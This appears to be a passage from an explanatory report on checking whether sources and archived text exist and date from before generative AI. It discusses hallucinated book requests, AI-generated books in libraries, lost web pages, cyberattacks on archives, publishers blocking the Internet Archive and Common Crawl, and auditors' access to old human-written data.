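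Catalogues from before generative AI can also list sources that don't exist. In a news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the librarian Marcyk recalls being "relatively certain" before ChatGPT that any citation she received existed somewhere. That was usually right, but *The mystery of the phantom reference* (2017) describes a non-existent article, "The art of writing a scientific article", that had collected nearly 400 citations. It appeared as a reference in a publisher's instructions to authors. An index frozen in 2021 could therefore list it if the index built entries from citations. Records of books that a library holds are safer evidence that a source exists.

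### Requests for imaginary books, and real books by machines

Reference librarian Eddie Kristan told 404 Media that library users had been asking him for non-existent books since late 2022 (*Librarians Are Being Asked To Find AI-Hallucinated Books*). Requests increased in 2025 after special sections of the *Chicago Sun-Times* and *The Philadelphia Inquirer* printed an AI-generated summer reading list that credited invented titles to real authors. According to Slashdot's summary of the report, Kristan now routinely checks WorldCat, which combines the catalogues of many libraries. If a supposedly new novel by a well-known author is missing from both WorldCat and the publisher's list, that is strong evidence that the book was invented.

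Unlike invented sources, AI-written books exist, so a catalogue can list them accurately even when their contents are false. American Libraries' *Books by Bots* (2025) describes a Virginia librarian who ordered a children's book about rabbits after seeing only its cover in the catalogue. The book claimed that rabbits can make their own clothes, and she suspects that AI wrote it.

Many libraries subscribe to the whole catalogue of the e-book service Hoopla and pay for what their users borrow, so they do not choose each book individually. In February 2025, 404 Media's *AI-Generated Slop Is Already In Your Public Library* reported that low-quality, apparently AI-generated books were reaching readers this way. Hoopla then promised librarians that it would do more to stop them. That September, its president told American Libraries that the industry still had no standard for labelling AI-generated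 books. A recent catalogue entry is therefore weak evidence that a person wrote the book, whereas an entry in a 2019 catalogue dates from before AI-generated books were common.

### Archives, small presses and other languages

Unpublished records are the hardest to check. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Important notice* warns that chatbots invent catalogue numbers, descriptions of documents and even whole platforms. Vergano's *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals* names two of these inventions, the *Journal of International Relief* and the International Humanitarian Digital Repository. The notice's claim that these tools always produce an answer is too strong, since Gemini replied that it knew of no program matching the description of AutoSketch. But the notice is right that a search can also fail because the reference is incomplete or another institution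 holds the document.

The Library of Virginia estimates that ChatGPT generated 15% of the reference questions it receives by email. Sarah Falls, who works there, told Vergano that it is much harder for staff to prove that a unique record does not exist. Several libraries normally hold copies of a published book, but there may be only one copy of a letter. Archive catalogues often describe a whole box or folder without listing each letter in it. An archivist can still check whether the reference number fits the archive's numbering and whether the collection it names covers the right years.

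Books from small presses are easy to mistake for invented or machine-written ones. American Libraries advises caution with self-published books, small presses and authors who have no presence online, but a retired teacher's history of her village may fit all three. Her book could be missing from every national database and held by only one local library.

Besides gaps in coverage, language can make a real source hard to find. An Arabic title can have several spellings in Latin letters, and an author writing in English may cite only a translated title, which no search for the original wording will match. Before deciding that such a work is invented, a checker should search in the original script, try the national library of the country where it supposedly appeared, and ask the person who cited it for a photograph of the title page.

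## How can the archives be lost or closed, and who can use them?

Suppose an auditor in 2026 needs a local newspaper's report of a 2018 council vote. Perhaps no crawler captured the page, or a disk failure destroyed the only copy. An archive may have a copy but hide it from the public at the publisher's request, or let people read it in the archive's building but forbid them to run a program over thousands of similar pages. Nobody can recover a page with no surviving copy, but an archive, a publisher or a court can reopen one that is hidden or restricted.

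### Pages that vanish from the live web

For a 2024 study, Pew Research Center drew nearly a million pages at random from Common Crawl's snapshots of 2013 to 2023 and checked which still existed in October 2023. A quarter were gone, including 38% of those from 2013. Sawood Alam, a data scientist at the Internet Archive, later found that the Wayback Machine had saved roughly 15% of the vanished pages.

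More than 15% of the pages survive somewhere, because Pew took its whole sample from Common Crawl, which had a copy of each sampled page. The study therefore shows how fast the live web loses pages, but not how many are lost for good. The sample could not include pages that no crawler ever reached, and no list exists from which to count them.

Some Common Crawl copies are also incomplete. According to a notice attached to Common Crawl's *Setting the Record Straight* (2025), the crawler cut off every file at 1 MiB, or about a million characters, until March 2025. Ordinary articles are far shorter, so this mainly affects long documents. Common Crawl also says that it does not log in to websites or go behind paywalls, and that it obeys robots.txt, a public file in which a site's owner lists the crawlers that should stay out, although compliance is voluntary.

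Local news depends especially on archives. More than 2,100 American newspapers have closed since 2004, according to Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive*. Articles can also disappear while their publisher is still in business. Karl Bode, who has been a journalist for several decades, writes in Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026) that website owners have deleted the vast majority of his work.

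### Two cyberattacks

In October 2023 a criminal group attacked the British Library, copied about 600 gigabytes of its files and destroyed some of its servers. In a review published in March 2024, the library said it had secure copies of its digital collections but no working systems on which to restore them. A searchable version of the main catalogue came back in January 2024, but the archived British websites stayed offline for much longer.

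In October 2024, attackers stole the records of about 31 million Internet Archive user accounts, and a flood of automated requests knocked the site offline. The Wayback Machine returned within days, but at first people could only open old captures, not save new ones.

Both attacks made archived pages and books unavailable, but neither is known to have destroyed any. Such an outage is a serious problem for an audit with a deadline. The British Library's experience suggests that a backup is of little immediate use unless somebody else can put it online. A second library with its own copy and servers could have done that.

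### Books withdrawn after a lawsuit

The Internet Archive scanned printed books it owned and lent each scan to one reader at a time. Early in the pandemic it suspended the waiting lists, and in June 2020 four publishers, led by Hachette, sued. A federal appeals court confirmed in September 2024 that the lending infringed copyright. The Internet Archive has withdrawn more than 500,000 books from lending as a result.

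The lawsuit closed access to the scanned books, but the scans and their catalogue entries still exist. If a chatbot quotes a biography from 1994, an auditor can still confirm from the catalogue that the book exists, but may have to find a printed copy to check the quotation.

A lawsuit can also threaten an archive's finances. Record companies sued the Internet Archive over its digital copies of old 78 rpm records and claimed up to about $700 million. *L'enclosure des communs numériques sous la pression de l'IA* (Fines Schlumberger, 2026) puts the Internet Archive's annual revenue at about $27 million, so the claim was some 26 times that amount. The two sides settled in September 2025.

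### Publishers against the Wayback Machine

Reddit began the current round of blocks in August 2025. From then on, the Wayback Machine could capture Reddit's home page but not its discussions, comments or user profiles, SiliconANGLE's *Reddit says its blocking the Internet Archive to stop sneaky AI scrapers* (2025) reports. Reddit had restricted AI companies' access to its own site and said some of them were getting its data from the Wayback Machine.

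Newspapers followed, including *The New York Times*, which confirmed that it was "hard blocking" the Internet Archive's crawlers. EFF describes this as using technical measures that go beyond robots.txt. At the end of 2025, the newspaper also added one of the crawlers, archive.org_bot, to its robots.txt file.

Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about journalism, checked the robots.txt files of 1,167 news sites and reported in January 2026 that 241 of them, in nine countries, disallowed at least one crawler associated with the Internet Archive. Most of the blocking at that stage was the policy of one company, USA Today Co. (formerly Gannett), which owned 87% of the 241 sites, or about 210, but only 18% of all the sites checked. Of the roughly 960 sites that other companies owned, about 31, or 3%, blocked a crawler.

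*More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access* (Deck and Tameez, 2026) reports that the count had reached 382 sites in ten countries by May, 342 of them local. Many belonged to five American chains: USA Today Co., McClatchy, Advance Local, MediaNews Group and Tribune Publishing. heise online's *Fighting AI training* calls this a rise of more than 50% in four months. The real rise may have been smaller, because the reporters had added the crawler Heritrix to their search and checked some sites outside the original database, so some of the 141 extra sites could already have been blocking the archive in January.

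WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026) cites another widely repeated but less useful figure, from an analysis in which 23 major news sites blocked a crawler called ia_archiverbot. Mark Graham, the Wayback Machine's director, told Deck and Tameez that the Wayback Machine does not use that crawler. The blocks show that the 23 publishers wanted to keep their pages out of the archive, but blocking ia_archiverbot alone would not do so.

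The blocks were still in place in November 2026, when Fines Schlumberger said the movement had grown since January. Publishers are also organising to get paid. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news* that *The New York Times*, the news agency AFP and *The Economist* were among more than 40 new members in October of SPUR, a coalition that sets standards for how AI companies use and pay for news. If AI companies bought licences, publishers would have less reason to fear a free copy in an archive, though they might want to protect what they were selling.

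### Are the publishers' fears justified?

A spokesperson for *The New York Times* said AI companies were using its articles on the Internet Archive to compete directly with it, in violation of copyright law. *The Guardian* was more concerned about the archive's API, which lets programs request structured data. Robert Hahn, the newspaper's head of business affairs, called the API "an obvious place" for AI companies to extract articles. He considered the Wayback Machine "less risky" because its data is less well structured, according to Pixel Envy's *Publishers Are Restricting Internet Archive, Access Attempting to Avoid A.I. Scraping*.

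There is little evidence for these fears. No publisher has confirmed to Nieman Lab that an AI company took its articles from the Wayback Machine, and *The Guardian* described its own measures as precautionary. But in MediaPost's *Reddit To Block Wayback Machine In Effort To Prevent Content Scraping*, a Reddit spokesperson refers to instances of AI companies scraping Reddit data from the Wayback Machine, without naming any company. The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine* reports that a *Washington Post* analysis in 2023 found data from the Internet Archive in major training datasets. This makes it plausible that AI companies get articles through the Archive, but it does not show that anyone has copied a newspaper in bulk that way.

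Graham replied in Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* (2026) that the concerns were "understandable, but unfounded". The Wayback Machine limits download rates, filters and monitors its traffic, and responds to new scraping methods. Its terms allow use only for scholarship and research. Graham concedes that the systems could be better, and he can't prove that no scraper gets through. But the publishers have not shown that blocking the archive keeps their work out of AI models, which can learn the same articles from other copies.

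At least one block predates the argument about AI. *The New York Times* blocked the crawler ia_archiver in its robots.txt file in 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release, and declined to tell The Intercept (2023) why. Readers had used the Wayback Machine to expose unannounced changes to its articles. The block probably kept little out of the archive, because ia_archiver belonged to another company, Alexa Internet, which stopped supplying the Internet Archive at the end of 2020.

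Measures against scrapers can also hinder auditors. A researcher who wants 10,000 old pages to test a detector has to send at least 10,000 requests, and that traffic looks much like an AI company's crawler. In a comment on one of the Techdirt articles, an anonymous reader complained of being locked out after opening three items. One complaint proves little, but anyone planning a large sample should ask the Internet Archive first.

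### Which blocks hide old captures?

Stopping the crawler today does not damage the record from before 2022, because a new capture can't prove that a text is that old. It does hinder later work, such as checking whether a publisher has changed an article since then.

Hiding captures that already exist is far more harmful. Before 2017 an owner could do this by editing the site's robots.txt file. The Internet Archive then changed its policy, and owners now have to ask it to hide pages. It still seems to respect robots.txt when deciding what to capture, as heise online found for *El País* and *Le Monde*.

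| Site | New captures | Captures from before 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Home page only | The announced block doesn't cover them |
| *The New York Times* | Blocked | The block doesn't hide them, but some articles were already missing in 2023 |
| *El País*, *Le Monde* | Apparently stopped | A robots.txt rule alone doesn't hide them |
| *The Guardian* | Continue | Articles hidden; home and topic pages visible |
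| *Des Moines Register* | Disallowed by robots.txt | Hidden |

*The Guardian* lets the crawler in but has its articles filtered out of the Wayback Machine's public interface and API. Looking up the *Des Moines Register*, a USA Today Co. newspaper, returns a message that the address "has been excluded from the Wayback Machine". Both cases harm the pre-2022 record. Deck and Tameez counted robots.txt rules, not exclusions, so an unknown number of their 382 sites still have visible old captures.

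Hidden captures also weaken other archives that depend on them. Wikipedia links to more than 2.6 million news articles in the Wayback Machine, according to The Next Web. If a 2022 Wikipedia dump cites a capture that is no longer visible, an auditor can't use it to check whether the article supported the claim. Archive.today may have a copy, but its operator has altered pages. A national library or the publisher's own files would be safer, though even those can have gaps. Graham says a senior researcher at *The New York Times* told him the newspaper used the Wayback Machine to find material missing from its own archives.

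### The dispute over Common Crawl

Common Crawl's files are open to everyone, so removing an article is harder. In November 2025 *The Atlantic* reported that articles from *The New York Times* and Danish publishers were still available there, although Common Crawl had agreed to remove the *Times* content and had confirmed a request from the Danish publishers. The magazine said Common Crawl appeared to be lying to publishers.

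Common Crawl denied this the same day. It said it cannot edit its WARC files after publication without breaking their integrity. It therefore leaves the addresses out of later crawls and hides them from its public search tools and indexes. A "no captures" search result reflects how the index was made, not what the files contain.

The explanation is technically sound, but it supports part of the complaint. Common Crawl could publish new files without the disputed records, though this would be expensive. A publisher that searched for its own articles and found no captures would naturally have believed they were gone.

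Auditors can make the same mistake. An auditor checking whether a model could have learned from a certain newspaper article might find no trace of it in the index for 2019. The article may still be in the 2019 files, and a developer who downloaded them in full would have got it. To find out, the auditor has to search the files themselves, which total tens of terabytes per snapshot.

*The Atlantic*'s other charge was that the archive contains paywalled articles, although Common Crawl says it never goes behind a paywall. Both statements can be true, because some newspaper sites send the whole article to every visitor and then use a script to hide it. A crawler that does not run scripts stores the full text.

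In June 2026 the publishers' trade body Digital Content Next sent Common Crawl a legal letter demanding that it stop collecting members' protected content and delete what it already had (Tobitt, 2026, *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*). In the letter, the group accuses Common Crawl of confirming that it was complying with removal requests and only later saying that the cost of the technical work had prevented it from doing so. Common Crawl's director, Rich Skrenta, declined to comment on the letter.

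Deleting the archives would hurt outside auditors more than the companies they audit. People have downloaded training datasets tens of millions of times from Hugging Face and other sites, according to PPC Land, and developers can keep their copies even if Common Crawl deletes its own. Auditors who arrived later could not examine text that the models had already learned from.

Opt-outs also affect comparisons between old and new crawls. To alert people who use its data, Common Crawl publishes every legal request to exclude a site. The list names the BBC, the *Financial Times*, Reuters and many others, and a single entry covers more than 900 news sites. Suppose 24 out of 100 pages in a crawl are AI-written and 10 of the 76 human-written pages are from newspapers. If the newspapers opt out, the AI-written share rises from 24% to 27% even though no AI-written pages were added. Researchers can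 avoid this by comparing only the sites that appear in both crawls.

### What an outside auditor can use

Most of the archives that are easiest to use in bulk contain either open web pages or very old books.

| Collection | What an outsider can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | Download everything | Little from behind paywalls or logins |
| Wikipedia dumps | Download everything | Old dumps have to come from other archives |
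| Wayback Machine | Open single captures | Limits on bulk downloads; some sites hidden |
| Institutional Books | Download the text after accepting terms | Mostly books old enough to be out of copyright |
| HathiTrust | Download word counts, or apply to run programs on the text | Copyrighted text can't leave its computers |
| UK legal deposit | Read on library premises | One reader at a time for each item |
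| Social media platforms | Apply or pay for data | The platform or regulator decides |

Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, keeps only recent dumps on its own server, so an auditor who wants the one from August 2022 has to get it from the Internet Archive or another mirror. Wikimedia also publishes files with the full history of every article, from which anyone can rebuild most of the encyclopedia as it stood in 2022, except for articles that administrators have since deleted. Downloading these files also puts less load on Wikimedia's servers than crawling its pages. Fines Schlumberger reports that bots account for 35% of page views on Wikimedia's sites but 65% of the most expensive traffic, because they fetch large numbers of rarely read pages.

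Harvard's Institutional Books, released in June 2025, supplied most of TypewriterLM's training text. Harvard Library had scanned 1,075,899 volumes with Google, and the release contains the 983,004 that its makers identified as out of copyright. These volumes hold about 242 billion tokens, and fewer than half of the volumes are in English. They are useful for training historical language models and for checking old quotations, but they are too old to serve as a control sample for modern web pages. Their catalogue dates also need checking, as TypewriterLM's leaks showed.

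HathiTrust, a partnership of research libraries, has more than 17 million scanned volumes, many of them in copyright. Anyone can search these to see which pages a word appears on, and download a table of how often each word occurs on each page. For anything more, a researcher can apply to use a "data capsule", a virtual computer inside HathiTrust's system. The researcher installs the software, the system cuts the capsule off from the internet before opening the books, and staff check the results before releasing them. Access to the copyrighted books is mainly for people at member institutions, so an independent auditor may need a university partner.

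Word counts are enough for an auditor to find out whether "delve" was becoming more common before 2022, but a detector needs the words in their original order. An open detector such as Binoculars could in principle run inside the capsule, but Pangram's commercial detectors could not if they required sending the text to the company's servers.

British law gives six libraries a copy of nearly everything published in the country, including websites. Under regulations from 2013, people can read the electronic copies only on the libraries' premises, and each library can show a given item to only one reader at a time. A researcher can check what a newspaper reported in 2018 under these rules, but could not realistically build a control sample of 10,000 articles.

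Platforms are less accessible to researchers than they were when people wrote the posts. Twitter (now X) ended free access for researchers in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for studying public Facebook posts, in August 2024. European law now lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms, but only to study risks such as disinformation or harm to public health. Measuring how often a detector mistakes old forum posts for AI-written text may not qualify.

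### The missing decades

American copyright has expired on everything published before 1931. The Internet Archive began collecting web pages in 1996, and Common Crawl started more than ten years later. For most of the period between 1931 and these web archives, there is no large collection of full text that anyone can download. The main exceptions are American books from 1931 to 1963 whose owners never filed the copyright renewal that the law then required.

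Copyright protects both a novel from 1960 and a blog post from 2015, but it blocks access only to the novel, mostly for practical reasons. The blogger put the post where a crawler could copy it, and the crawler's operator did so without asking, relying on the American doctrine of fair use. To copy the novel, someone had to get a printed book and scan it, and the libraries that did this mostly agreed not to give out the full text.

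The gap shrinks slowly, as books from 1931 will enter the American public domain on 1 January 2027 and those from 1932 a year later. For recent books, the copyright term depends on when the author dies. If someone published a book in 2021 at the age of 40 and lives to 80, the book will stay in copyright until the end of 2131.

AI companies can build private collections by buying and scanning books themselves. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that it was fair use for Anthropic to buy books and scan them to train its models, but not to build a library of pirated copies. This helps explain the trade in old books that Toohey describes. The ruling does not entitle a company to give its scans to an outside auditor, who would need to buy and scan the same books or use a service such as HathiTrust.

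European law lets universities and other research organisations copy any work they can lawfully access in order to analyse it by computer, and a publisher's contract can't forbid this. Everyone else, including a commercial auditing firm, may do so only if the owner has not reserved the right. Neither rule gives anyone access to a book or database they can't already read.

### Should old human data be shared?

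In the Harvard journal's article on model collapse, Maurice Chiodo, Rupprecht Podszun and colleagues argue for wider access to human-written data from before 2022 to protect competition. If training on AI-written text damages models, then companies that gathered clean data before ChatGPT have an advantage that newcomers can't reproduce. One of their proposals is federated learning, in which the data's owner trains another company's model on the owner's computers without handing the data over.

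The argument is weaker for web pages than for other kinds of text, because anyone can still download Common Crawl's old snapshots. It also depends on model collapse being a real threat to developers who keep their original data, which Gerstgrasser and colleagues dispute. The argument is stronger for private collections. Podszun told The Register that emails and other human communication from before 2022 were particularly valuable, and only a few companies have large amounts of them.

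Auditors have a better case for access than developers because they need far fewer pages. If a detector's false-positive rate is about 1%, a random sample of 10,000 human-written pages from different sites is enough to measure it to within 0.2 percentage points. An archive could let auditors make this measurement inside a secure system without supplying any pages for training.

Rights holders object to being included without being asked. Digital Content Next insists in its letter that "copyright law is not an opt-out regime", so publishers shouldn't have to register a refusal. *The Atlantic* has also blocked the Wayback Machine. Its chief executive, Nicholas Thompson, worries that anything placed there will reach everyone building smaller products as well as the big AI companies. But Common Crawl argues that the "right to read" should include the "right to mine", though it accepts that copyright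 applies when a model reproduces a whole book from its training data.

Keeping the text inside a secure system addresses much of the publishers' objection. There is also a legal precedent in a 2014 ruling by an American appeals court, which found that HathiTrust's searchable database of copyrighted books was fair use, partly because people could search the books without being able to read them. That ruling did not cover a service that trains commercial models, so it supports access for auditing more clearly than it supports the proposal for federated learning.

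Privacy is a harder problem. Someone who wrote about an illness on a forum in 2014 and deleted the post in 2023 did not expect an archive to keep it for testing AI. Reddit wanted the Internet Archive to remove posts that its users had deleted. European data-protection law gives people a right to have personal data erased, with exceptions for research and for archiving in the public interest.

Erasure also conflicts with the need for an archive that never changes, because removing one post from a WARC file changes the file's hash. An archive can reduce the conflict by publishing a separate hash for each record before it removes anything. It can then delete the post and note the date of removal, and auditors can still verify every other record.

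Chiodo told The Register that leaving such a collection to a government would be a security risk, and that a government people trust now might not deserve that trust later. Podszun thought several competing holders would be safer. Several holders would also make the collection harder to lose to a cyberattack or a lawsuit, but each extra copy of private emails or deleted posts is another that someone could steal.
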